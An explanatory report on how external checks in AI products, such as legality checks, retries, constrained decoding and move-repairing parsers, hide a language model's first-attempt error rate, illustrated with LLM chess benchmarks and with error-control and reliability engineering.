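# External checks in AI products and what they hide about the model's own competence

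## Models, products and the checks between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most people use these models through products such as chatbots, coding assistants and game-playing programs. These products seldom show the model's first output unchanged. Other software may restrict the model's options as it generates text, discard answers that break a rule, ask the model again, correct small errors, or run a separate program to get the answer. Users usually see only the final result, so they may learn little about how often the model itself was wrong.

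For example, Kaggle, a data-science site, runs a platform where language models play chess against each other. The documentation of Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* describes the code that connects each model to the board. Suppose a model is playing White and the game has opened 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. The code sends the model a prompt with the position as a line of text, the side to move, and an instruction to finish with "Final Answer:" and a move. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning and ends with "O-O", the notation for castling kingside. The move is illegal because White's bishop is still between the king and the rook.

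A small program, the parser, extracts "O-O" from the text and doesn't find it among the legal moves. The code then prompts the model again. Kaggle's guide to writing this kind of software, *Create an LLM Harness*, has a template for the second message, which here would begin, 'You suggested move "O-O" but this is not a legal move.' This time the model answers "Bb5", and the bishop moves to b5 on the screen. A spectator sees the Spanish Opening, a respectable choice, and can't tell from the board that the model first tried to castle.

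### Model, harness, system

In this report, the *model* is the trained network alone, which takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The *harness* is the code that prompts the model, reads its output, applies checks and carries out its actions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes the harnesses in Game Arena as the frameworks that connect a model to the game and enforce the rules. The *system* is the model, the harness and everything else around them, and a *product* is a system that somebody sells or offers to users.

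Usage in the field is looser than this. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffolding (the instructions, tool descriptions and output format) from the harness, which runs the loop and determines when it stops. It also records a broader usage in which "harness" means everything except the model. The broader usage is more useful for discussing checks because a check can be in either layer.

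Where the model ends is also partly a matter of choice. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the function that turns a list of tokens into a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. They treat the step that converts scores into probabilities and the rule that picks a token as "background conditions", like the lighting in an eye test. They call the choice largely conventional and suggest as a rule of thumb that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation of a model may as well count as part of it.

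*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act seeks to give model providers and system providers different duties. Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, treats models as components that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. By that reasoning, the European Commission counts a typical AI agent as a system because it has some kind of interface. Developers make a similar distinction when they test. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation of an agent measures the harness and the model working together.

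### What a check tests

A *check* is any procedure outside the model that restricts, rejects, repairs or replaces its output. Developers have good reason to add checks, because language models acting as agents often attempt actions that their environment prohibits (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026, *AutoHarness*). People often write harnesses by hand to prevent this.

Every check needs a *specification*, a statement of what counts as acceptable output. For the *legality check* in the chess example, the specification is the rules of chess as a programmer wrote them down, which can differ from the actual rules. In Lines of Action, a board game in which each side tries to join its pieces into one group, one move can complete both groups. The standard rules then award the game to the opponent, while the game software behind these harnesses awards it to the player who moved. Kaggle tells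 harness writers to follow the software, because the software scores the games.

A specification also omits some requirements. In the position above, White could play 3. Nxe5, which gives up a knight for a pawn. The legality check accepts this move because the rules of chess permit bad moves. If the aim was to play well, the move is an *undetected error*, a wrong output that the check accepts. The attempt to castle counts toward the *first-attempt error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check has acted. A spectator can find the lost knight by studying the game, but not the castling attempt, because it never appears on the board.

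### Where checks act

The same castling mistake would leave different traces depending on where the harness deals with it.

Before the model generates a move, the harness can put a list of the legal moves into the prompt, which Game Arena offers as an option. Castling would not be on the list, so the model would be less likely to propose it, but it still could. The list is therefore a check only in a loose sense. Kaggle's guide advises against including it because it makes the prompt longer and encourages the model to pick from the listed options. In checkers, where captures are compulsory, finding the legal moves is part of the difficulty, so the list also gives away part of the game. Kaggle makes an exception for facts the model cannot work out, such as the cards in its own hand.

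During generation, the harness can exclude tokens. At each step, it sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. Engineers call this *constrained decoding* when the output has to fit a format or grammar, and they call the list of exclusions an *action mask* when an agent chooses among actions. Suppose each chess move is one token, and the model gives 60 percent to castling, which is illegal in this position, 30 percent to Bb5 and 10 percent to Bc4. Excluding castling raises Bb5 to 75 percent and Bc4 to 25 percent. The system never proposes castling, so the logs contain no rejected attempt, and only someone who saved the original probabilities could tell that the model's most likely move was illegal.

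Most of Game Arena's harness operates after the model has generated a move. Its "rethinking" procedure is the retry in the opening example. After an illegal move, the harness can repeat the old prompt, add that the move was illegal, or add an explanation of which rule it broke. The number of retries is limited, but each one can hide the earlier error by producing a legal move. The alternative is majority voting, in which the harness gives the model the same prompt several times in parallel, takes the most frequent move (choosing at random if several tie) and tests only that move for legality. If it is illegal, the model fails the game. The harness therefore never detects illegal moves that lose the vote.

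The mildest way to handle a faulty output is to repair it. Game Arena's parser accepts stray characters and unusual notation, and matches what the model wrote to the nearest legal move. The match is sometimes a guess. When two knights can reach d2, proper notation specifies which one moves, as in "Nbd2" or "Nfd2". If the model writes only "Nd2", the harness picks a knight at random.

Finally, a program can compute the answer in the model's place. Hugging Face describes the usual arrangement, known as tool use, in which the model produces a request in a fixed format, the harness runs the matching program, and the result goes back into the model's input. A chatbot that multiplies two long numbers correctly may have sent them to a calculator, and Harding and Sharadin observe that a web interface may show no sign of such a call. Similarly, a chess harness could get the move from a chess engine,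 and the castling mistake would never arise because the model would not have chosen the move.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker who had unlimited memory and never got distracted or made slips. Real speech contains many false starts and changes of plan, and linguists have to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered. The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" follows those rules, but people avoid such phrases for reasons that Chomsky traces to things like the limits of memory.

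Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, chiefly to programs that classify images. Competence is what a system knows, performance is what it does, and "performance constraints" keep competence from showing in performance. Firestone borrows the method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor motor control would explain that too. So psychologists used a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. They showed them objects that floated without support, and the infants stared longer, as if surprised. The same method can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. A chimpanzee lacks the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax,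 which makes it safer to conclude that the competence was absent.

In these cases something incidental lowers performance, and the researcher removes it to assess the underlying competence. A check in an AI product can instead raise performance by supplying knowledge of the rules that the model may lack. Removing the check can therefore give better evidence of the model's own competence, even if performance gets worse. Firestone acknowledges that humans and machines may perform alike for quite different underlying reasons, but spends most of the article on failures that look worse than they are.

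Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", a word they use without implying any inner striving. In the full version, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across many test questions, the output is reliably a success whenever the best explanation of it is that the model was aiming at the task. To find out what an output was aimed at, they change the input. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will get the original sum right but fail the first of these tests.

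The word "reliably" is there because of an imaginary model that Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will eventually produce any correct answer, but they conclude that almost no claim about its abilities is true. If UNIFORM were put behind a legality check with unlimited retries, the system would play legal chess, though very slowly, and all the knowledge of the rules would be in the check.

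Harding and Sharadin's definition does not quite settle such cases, because it requires only that the model succeed under *some* background conditions, which can include scaffolding. Scaffolding ranges from a reminder of the rules in the prompt, which looks like fair help, to a filter that removes every illegal move, which looks like work done by something other than the model. They say that very complex scaffolding amounts to a new model. This is sensible, but it leaves many intermediate cases in which people disagree about whether to judge the model or the whole system.

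"The model can do it" can therefore mean that the model succeeds on the first attempt, at least once in k attempts, or on all k attempts. Anthropic's guide calls these pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. If each attempt independently has a 75 percent chance of success, three attempts yield at least one success about 98 percent of the time, but all three succeed only about 42 percent of the time. A product can reach the 98 percent figure only if something can identify which attempt succeeded. In chess, a legality check can do this for legal moves, but most requests for essays or advice have no equivalent check.

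It may also mean that the model succeeds given the right prompt. Adding worked examples or asking the model to reason step by step improves results on many tasks. Harding and Sharadin take the natural view that the prompt changes how well the capability shows, not the capability itself. A user who doesn't know the better prompt will still find that the product cannot do the task.

### Three ways to misread a product

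Product behaviour can overstate the model's competence, as it did in the chess game, and the written record may overstate it too. Kaggle's guide to reviewing harnesses warns that replay files keep only the final successful response for each move, unless someone has switched on a setting that saves the retries. Without that setting, a researcher who counted illegal moves in those files would miss the ones the check had rejected.

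A product's performance can understate the model's competence when a check rejects good work. Harding and Sharadin cite an analysis by Chen and colleagues in which the programming of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, seemed to get worse between two versions. The model had begun to format its code differently, and the test for success did not account for the change. If a product had used such a check, its users would have seen failures even when the model had written usable code.

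External checks can also make it look as if the model did work that other parts did. Some game harnesses contained a fallback for answers that the parser could not use. A model might write that it had considered g8 but went with h8. If h8 was illegal, the parser searched the text for any legal move, found g8, and played it. Kaggle calls this a "ghost fallback". With a plain retry, the move played is still one that the model gave as its answer. Here the model had rejected the move, but a spectator would attribute it to the model's judgement, whether the move won or lost the game. The model's next prompt would also list g8 among the moves it had played.

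## How rejecting and retrying changes the error rate

In the chess example, a program rejected the model's attempt to castle, prompted it again and got a legal move. A product may do this thousands of times a day. Three probabilities determine what its users see.

Suppose the check never rejects a right answer. Let *a* be the chance that an output is right, *b* the chance that it is wrong and the check catches it, and *u* the chance that it is wrong and the check accepts it. Then *a* + *b* + *u* = 1, and the first-attempt error rate is *b* + *u*.

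Suppose the system retries after each rejection, up to k attempts, and the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the probabilities on the next. The system gets no accepted output only if the check rejects all k outputs, which has probability bᵏ. The chance of an accepted output within k attempts is therefore 1 − bᵏ.

The probability that a wrong output is produced and accepted is u on the first attempt, bu on the second (after one rejection), b²u on the third, and so on. For a right output, the probabilities are a, ba and b²a. The ratio of wrong to right is u to a on every attempt, so the error rate among accepted outputs is u/(a + u), whatever k is.

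Model A has a = 0.60, b = 0.36 and u = 0.04, and receives 1,000 requests. On the first attempt, it gets 600 right, and the check catches 360 wrong answers and lets 40 through. Without retries, users receive 640 answers, of which 6.25 percent are wrong, and 360 requests get no answer. A second attempt at those 360 adds about 216 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which leaves the error rate at 6.25 percent. If the system keeps trying until the check accepts something, every request gets an answer, and about 62 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

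Rejecting answers lowers the error rate from 40 percent to 6.25 percent, and the whole drop happens on the first attempt. Retries turn refusals into answers, but some of those answers are wrong, so the number of wrong answers that reach users rises from 40 to about 62.

Real checks also reject some right answers. This causes extra retries and slightly raises the error rate among accepted outputs, because fewer right answers get through on each attempt. If A's check rejected one right answer in six, a would fall to 0.50 and the error rate would rise to 7.4 percent.

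### Two models with the same visible error rate

Now compare A with a better model, B, behind a check of its own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right (a) | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong and caught (b) | 36% | 4% |
| Wrong and accepted (u) | 4% | 6% |
| First-attempt error rate (b + u) | 40% | 10% |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Average attempts per accepted output | 1.56 | 1.04 |

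A makes four times as many errors as B, but users of the two products see the same error rate because the check catches 90 percent of A's errors and only 40 percent of B's. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call this share the coverage of a technique, meaning the probability that it works, given that an error has occurred.

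If both checks had 90 percent coverage, B's users would see an error rate of about 1.1 percent, and B would correctly look better. But two products rarely have the same check, and even the same check can have different coverage for different models. A's errors might mostly be answers in the wrong format, which a program easily detects, while B's might be well-formed answers with a wrong fact.

More generally, if d is the error rate that users see, the first-attempt error rate is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d). When d is 6.25 percent, the first-attempt error rate could be as low as 6.25 percent if the check catches nothing, or above 90 percent if it rejects nine outputs in ten. With a perfect check, u and d are both zero for any model that ever gets an answer right. A working legality check is perfect in this sense as long as only legality counts, so no illegal moves reach the board, whether the player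 is good or bad.

### Where the missing information goes

A and B still differ in how many attempts they need. With unlimited retries, the average number of attempts per answer is 1/(1 − b), so A needs 50 percent more than B. If every attempt uses the same amount of computing, A also uses 50 percent more computing per answer.

Communications engineers have long known this trade-off. Many data links use automatic repeat request, in which the receiver tests each block of data for errors and asks the sender to repeat any block that fails. Wübben's *Channel Coding 2*, a lecture course at the University of Bremen, derives the same formulas for such links. The error rate among accepted blocks is u/(1 − b), which equals u/(a + u), and the average time per block is the time for one attempt divided by 1 − b. The quality of the received data stays constant, while the throughput, the amount of data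 that gets through in a given time, depends on the condition of the link. Guth (1989), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also describes throughput falling as noise on the link increases.

The claim of constant quality depends on a very good check. One of Wübben's examples is an error-detecting code with 16 check bits, which catches 99.9985 percent of long bursts of errors. Almost no errors get through, so a noisier link barely changes the quality of the accepted data.

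With a weaker check, or enough noise, the quality does change, and a small u is reassuring only if a is much larger. Lin (1985), in *A Concatenated Coding Scheme for Error Control*, analysed a method that NASA adopted for its telecommand links. As the noise increased, the chance that an attempt produced an undetected error rose to a peak, then fell because the receiver was rejecting almost everything. The chance of a correct block fell even further. If the noise is so heavy that every bit is as likely to be wrong as right, an accepted block matches the original only by luck.

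Of the drawbacks of retrying, users are most likely to notice the delay. In Wübben's example of a geostationary satellite link, a signal and its acknowledgement take 0.48 seconds to make the full trip. If a block takes 0.02 seconds to send and the sender waits for each acknowledgement, every attempt takes half a second. A block would then take 0.78 seconds on average at A's rejection rate, compared with 0.52 seconds at B's.

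Engineers can hide the delay as well. Wübben says that high-speed data services on third-generation mobile networks run several of these exchanges in parallel, so that one can transmit while another waits. With enough exchanges running, the waiting no longer reduces throughput, though repeated blocks still take up capacity. An AI product could similarly run several attempts at once and return the first that passes. Its users would notice little delay, and the extra attempts would appear only in the provider's computing bill.

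Factories that inspect goods in batches also improve quality through work the buyer doesn't see. In one common procedure, inspectors test a sample from each lot. If the sample contains too many defective items, they inspect the whole lot and replace every defective item with a good one. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives formulas for the defects that remain and the number of items inspected.

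Suppose each lot has 1,000 items, and inspectors check a sample of 50 and reject the lot if they find any defective item. By these formulas, a production line with 1 percent defective items and one with 3.4 percent would both ship goods that are about 0.57 percent defective. The inspectors would examine about 425 items per lot from the better line and about 830 from the worse one.

As the incoming lots get worse, the share of defective items shipped first rises and then falls back to zero, because the inspectors eventually replace every defective item in every lot. A buyer could therefore see quality improve while production got worse. Plain retries don't have this effect when the check's coverage stays the same, because each new answer comes from the same model. The effect can arise when the harness replaces rejected answers with ones from a better source, such as a chess engine.

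### Errors that come back

Suppose a chess-playing model makes an illegal move 2 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, and needs 40 moves to finish a game. If one illegal move ends the game, the model finishes 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, of its games. If it gets up to four attempts at each move, the chance that all four are illegal is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, and it finishes practically every game.

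Suppose that half of those errors come from positions in which the player always fails. Perhaps it never notices a certain kind of pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. One position in a hundred is then hopeless, and the player gets through 40 moves with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. Four attempts remove nearly all of the other errors, but even a hundred attempts would not raise the probability above 67 percent.

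Without retries, a player with independent errors and a player with a blind spot both finish 45 percent of their games, so you can't tell from those results whether errors are random or *systematic*, meaning that they recur whenever the same input does. A second attempt reveals the difference, because after one illegal move the player with independent errors fails again 2 percent of the time, while the player with the blind spot fails again about half the time.

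Avizienis and colleagues make the same distinction for faults in computers. They call a fault "solid" if engineers can reliably reproduce the conditions that trigger it, and "elusive" if they can't. An error that recurs on a retry suggests that the fault is not intermittent. Rerunning the same program works well against elusive faults, which they say make up most of the design faults left in large, complex software. Solid design faults call for a second, separately designed program. In an AI product, that could mean switching to a different model when a request keeps failing, which helps only if the other model doesn't have the same weakness.

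Language models can produce either kind of error. Their answers to the same prompt vary because systems usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If a system always picks the most probable token, repeating the same prompt should produce the same answer, so retrying doesn't help. Even with random choices, a model that assigns 95 percent probability to an illegal move will usually repeat it. Experiments in games have found that language models' retries are correlated.

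A harness can try to keep the model from repeating an error by telling it what went wrong, as Game Arena's harness can. The second attempt then has its own values of a, b and u, which may be better or worse than those of the first. Retransmission over data links is similar. Wübben describes receivers that discard a faulty block, so the chance of error is the same each time if the link stays the same. Other receivers keep the faulty block and combine it with the next copy, which lowers the chance of error with every repetition.

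Most tasks lie between pure chance and certain failure. If each chess position has its own probability of an illegal move, the chance that four attempts all fail is the average of the fourth powers of those probabilities. When some positions are harder than others, this is larger than the fourth power of the average probability, so an estimate that uses only the average error rate will understate how often all four attempts fail.

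When requests vary in difficulty, the error rate among accepted outputs also changes with k. Suppose half of a product's requests are easy, with B's probabilities, and half are hard, with a = 0.20, b = 0.70 and u = 0.10. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 12.7 percent without retries to 19.8 percent with unlimited retries. The check rejects most first attempts at the hard requests, but with enough retries each of those requests gets an accepted answer, and a third of these answers are wrong. A limit on retries would leave more of the hard requests unanswered, which may be better for users who would otherwise trust a wrong answer.

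### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The general idea dates back to the early days of computing. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. One of his methods was to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the majority's output. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 2 percent, this is about 0.12 percent.

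Unlike a legality check, a vote only requires outputs to agree, so nobody has to specify what a right answer is. It is also much less effective when errors are common. If three machines choose between two possible outputs and each is independently wrong 40 percent of the time, the majority is still wrong 35 percent of the time.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the combined error rate becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can keep errors under control only if ε is below one sixth. At ε = 8 percent, the error rate settles at about 10 percent. The vote can't be more reliable than the part that counts it, and an AI product likewise can't rely on a check beyond the check's accuracy.

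To get lower error rates, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle and took the state shared by nearly all the wires in a bundle as its signal. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating about once every five microseconds. If each basic component failed once in 200 operations, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He concluded that this was impractical with the technology of the time.

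These results assume that errors are independent. Without that assumption, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error rate after a vote was at most ε + 3η, which is higher than the starting rate η, so errors might accumulate from step to step. He also warned that when a component's output returns to its own input, the machine may perpetuate an earlier mistake. He proposed shuffling the wires in each bundle so that errors didn't stay together. He called a constant error probability unrealistic, because the chance of failure could depend on a component's inputs and history, and could differ between components.

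### Faults that redundancy hides

Engineers call it *fault masking* when spare parts or voting keep a fault from affecting the output. Avizienis and colleagues warn that masking alone will hide "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". Suppose three machines vote on each output, and one breaks and always gives the wrong answer. The majority is now wrong whenever either of the other two is wrong. If each of those has a 2 percent error rate, the combined rate rises from 0.12 percent to almost 4 percent, about twice that of a single working machine. More than 96 percent of the outputs are still right, so a user may not notice that a machine has broken.

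Retries can hide a decline in a model in the same way. Suppose an update raises the rate of illegal moves from 2 to 20 percent for the chess player with independent errors and four attempts per move. It would still finish about 94 percent of its games. Without retries, it would finish about one in 7,500. If the rate then doubled to 40 percent, the player would finish only about 35 percent of its games, even with four attempts per move. Someone who tracked only the share of games finished would see a small drop and then a collapse, although the model's error rate had already risen tenfold by the time of the small drop.

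Engineers call problems like this *latent*. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and an error latent until something detects it. Latent failures are especially dangerous in aviation, where a backup may have stopped working long before the crew needs it. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration proposal to limit the likelihood of catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could be latent. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the agency's final rule took effect that September and applies to systems such as flight controls on newly certified airplanes.

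Regular testing limits how long such a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose a backup pump breaks on average once in 10,000 hours, and nobody can tell because the main pump is running. If mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours and repair it when necessary, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about 5 percent. Testing it every 10 hours lowers that chance to about 0.05 percent, even though the pump is just as likely to break.

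Computer engineers have similar routines. Avizienis and colleagues list the checking of spare parts and "memory scrubbing", in which a program checks stored data for small errors and corrects them before they build up. They add that practical systems with masking generally also detect errors, so that a fault can be handled even when the output is right. The equivalent in an AI product is to record every rejected output and watch the rejection rate. In the chess example, that rate would have risen tenfold as soon as the update arrived.

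A record of rejections contains only the errors that the check caught. To estimate coverage, the share of all errors that a check catches, engineers use *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce faults and count how many the protective mechanism handles. A developer can do the same with a check by giving it outputs known to be wrong. If it rejects 90 of 100, its coverage for that kind of error is about 90 percent. This estimate applies to the model's own errors only if the planted errors resemble them. A check that catches 90 percent of planted formatting errors could still miss most of the model's mistakes.

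## Chess with illegal moves rejected, retried or replaced

A short program can list every legal move in a chess position with very little computation, so a legality check can catch every illegal move. Researchers can therefore count a model's illegal moves exactly and compare how different harnesses handle them.

Playing legal moves is also different from playing well. ChessBenchLLM's public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists language models alongside a program that picks legal moves at random. The program is rated 400, the lowest possible on the scale, which comes from the chess site Lichess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, set to high reasoning effort, is rated 1867, although about 2 percent of its first attempts at a move are illegal.

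### What a legal move requires

A harness can give a model the list of moves so far, a description of the current board, or both. The usual description is a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, the position in which the model in the first example tried to castle, the FEN is

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3`

Letters stand for pieces, with capitals for White, and digits stand for runs of empty squares. The last row, RNBQKB1R, has a bishop and an empty square between White's king and the rook on the right, so White can't castle there yet. The letters "KQkq" mean that both players keep the right to castle on either side later, because no king or rook has moved. A model that treated those letters as permission to castle at once would make the mistake in the example.

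With only a move list, the model has to work out the position. "Nc6" gives the knight's destination but not the square it came from, and the right to castle depends on whether the king or rook has moved at any point in the game. Whichever description it gets, the model must then apply the rules. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, points out that this takes some looking ahead, because a move is illegal if the opponent could reply by capturing the player's king.

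*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests these skills separately. Some of its 1,100 questions on basic rules give a FEN and ask where the pieces are. Others ask for all the legal moves. A third kind gives a position and up to 15 half-moves (one player's turn each) and asks for the resulting FEN. A model that fails only at the resulting FEN can read a board but can't keep one up to date. The models tested had weaknesses in all five of the benchmark's categories, which range from these basics to choosing the best commentary on a position.

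### Four attempts and a forfeit

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a three-day knockout tournament between eight language models. A model that failed to produce a legal move in four attempts lost the game. In *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, Pinhata (2025) reports that all four matches on the first day ended 4–0.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games to OpenAI's o3, none of which lasted more than eight moves. It played good moves as long as the game followed a well-known opening. After that, it sometimes listed pieces on the wrong squares in its written comments. At other times it located the pieces correctly but tried to move them illegally.

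These failures look systematic. In Kimi K2's 289 games on ChessBenchLLM, 18.5 percent of its first attempts at a move were illegal. If errors at that rate were independent, it would fail four times in a row within eight moves in only about 1 percent of games. Even at an error rate of 50 percent, it would forfeit four games out of four that quickly only about 3 percent of the time. Kimi K2 seems to have reached positions it couldn't handle, and retrying didn't help.

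Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind later attributed 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the chess competition to illegal moves. The figure probably comes from the full ranking, for which Google planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. It can't come from the exhibition alone, in which the model lost four games to xAI's Grok 4, because 78 percent of four isn't a whole number.

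The 78 percent is a share of losses, and the share of moves that were illegal could be much smaller. On ChessBenchLLM, with a different prompt and no extended reasoning, 4.7 percent of the same model's first attempts are illegal. A model with that error rate and four attempts per move would forfeit about one 40-move game in 5,000 if its errors were independent. If illegal moves caused most of the model's losses in Game Arena, its errors there were either far more common or, as with Kimi K2, likely to recur on every attempt.

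### The same games under other rules

Without retries, the first illegal attempt by either side would have ended each game. Kimi K2 would still have lost 4–0 unless o3 made an illegal attempt first in one of the games, which the results don't show. When both players often attempt illegal moves, this rule mostly rewards the one whose first illegal attempt comes later. If one player attempts an illegal move on 10 percent of its turns and the other on 5 percent, the player at 10 percent loses about two thirds of the games, even if it plays better chess.

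In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran games without retries and scored them in two ways. OpenAI's GPT-4 played 85 games against a very weak opponent that chose legal moves at random. It scored 99 percent in the 59 games where it made no illegal move, and 69 percent when Acher counted the other 26 as losses. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got through only 6 of 23 games without an illegal move, the two scores were 100 and 26 percent. The higher scores are somewhat inflated, since a quick, easy win leaves less time for an illegal move. Even so, the models lost almost all their points through illegal moves.

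If the Game Arena harness had instead played a random legal move after the fourth failure, no game could have ended in a forfeit, and the 78 percent would have become zero. Kimi K2's games against o3 would have continued and probably ended in four checkmates. Spectators would have seen a very weak player that appeared to know the rules.

Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy* describes a 2026 match in which random moves decided a game. GPT-5.5 won the first of two games against Claude Opus 4.8. Partway through the second, GPT-5.5 used up the tokens Sereda had bought, and the harness played random moves in its place until it lost. Sereda reports the cause, but someone who saw only the moves would think GPT-5.5's play had collapsed.

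Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, also replaced illegal moves with random legal ones in tests published in November 2024. Language models of various sizes played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, on a low setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that could play competitively. Unlike a chatbot, this model continues whatever text it receives. Willison's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024) recounts that Dynomight later attributed much of the difference to the chat format.

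No illegal move could reach the board in these tests. For the open models, which anyone can download and run, Dynomight used constrained decoding with a grammar that allowed only legal moves. OpenAI's models got up to ten tries at each move, and if all ten were illegal, the program picked a legal move at random.

Suppose an open model and an OpenAI model both give 80 percent of their probability to illegal moves. The grammar limits the open model to legal moves, so it chooses among them according to the probabilities it gives them, however small. On about 11 percent of turns, all ten of the OpenAI model's attempts are illegal, and it gets a random move, which is usually bad. If both models gave 95 percent to illegal moves, the OpenAI model would get a random move on about 60 percent of turns. It would probably lose more games than the open model, although both had the same first-attempt error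 rate.

If both models were wrong only half the time, ten tries would almost always be enough, and the two methods would have much the same effect. You can't tell from the win rates alone which case applies, because a system whose model knew the rules could win as often as one whose model relied on the grammar for nearly every move. Two of Dynomight's readers asked what had happened to the illegal moves, and one of them refused to believe there had been none. A reply referred them to the details at the end of the post.

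### One model's illegal moves, counted several ways

Carlini and Acher counted the illegal moves of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Carlini connected it to Lichess in September 2023, the week OpenAI released it, and gave it only a short header and the moves so far. In at least a few thousand moves, it never made an illegal one. It came closest when a human opponent castled kingside, written "O-O", and the model continued with "-O", which turned the opponent's move into queenside castling, "O-O-O". Carlini's code had left no space after the opponent's move, and adding one fixed the problem.

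In Acher's tests against Stockfish, 70 of 439 games, or 16 percent, contained output that wasn't a legal move. The 439 games had 23,066 moves in total, so only 0.3 percent of moves were at fault. The rate per game is much higher because an average game gave the model about 50 chances to go wrong.

Most of the 70 faulty outputs weren't chess moves. In 49 games the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, almost always when it was playing Black. White was usually winning at that point. Acher had Stockfish analyse 48 of these positions, and only four were unclear. The output could therefore count as an illegal move or as a resignation, depending on the specification. Other faulty outputs were the beginnings of comments, or pawn promotions that didn't name the new piece. If a repair step had dealt with all of these, 1.4 percent of the games would still have contained an illegal move.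 Of eight such moves that Acher examined by hand, three moved a pinned piece and three jumped over another piece illegally.

The prompts may explain part of the gap between the two tests. Both began with a header that included the final result, as files of recorded games do. Acher's header gave "1-0", while Carlini's gave a draw. A model that continues text might well end a lost game by writing the result already in the header.

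Acher decided not to let gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct try again when it output "1-0", a game result, instead of a move, asking, "Are we here to assess GPT or to assess a corrected GPT?" However, GPT-4 left so many promotions incomplete that Acher's code finished them automatically. Even with this help, 32 percent of GPT-4's 94 games against Stockfish contained an illegal move, and nearly all of these were real violations of the rules. The comparison therefore understates how much better gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct followed the rules.

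The model's illegal outputs had little effect on its estimated strength. Acher put its rating at 1743 based only on games without illegal outputs, and at 1696 with the remaining games counted as losses. The model was about to lose many of those remaining games anyway.

### Legality and strength in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since the first Game Arena tournament. Kelly reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its chess ranking by early 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation.

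ChessBenchLLM, a separate project from ChessBench, reports the percentage of legal moves for newer models. It gives each model the position in FEN, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning. A model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The percentages count only first attempts, not retries.

| Player | First attempts that are legal | Rating | Games |
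|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 99.8% | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 99.5% | 1996 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 99.7% | 1963 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 98.2% | 1867 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 99.6% | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.7% | 1148 | 30 |
| Random legal moves | 100% | 400 | 2,003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no extended reasoning) | 95.3% | 361 | 287 |
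| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | −138 | 289 |

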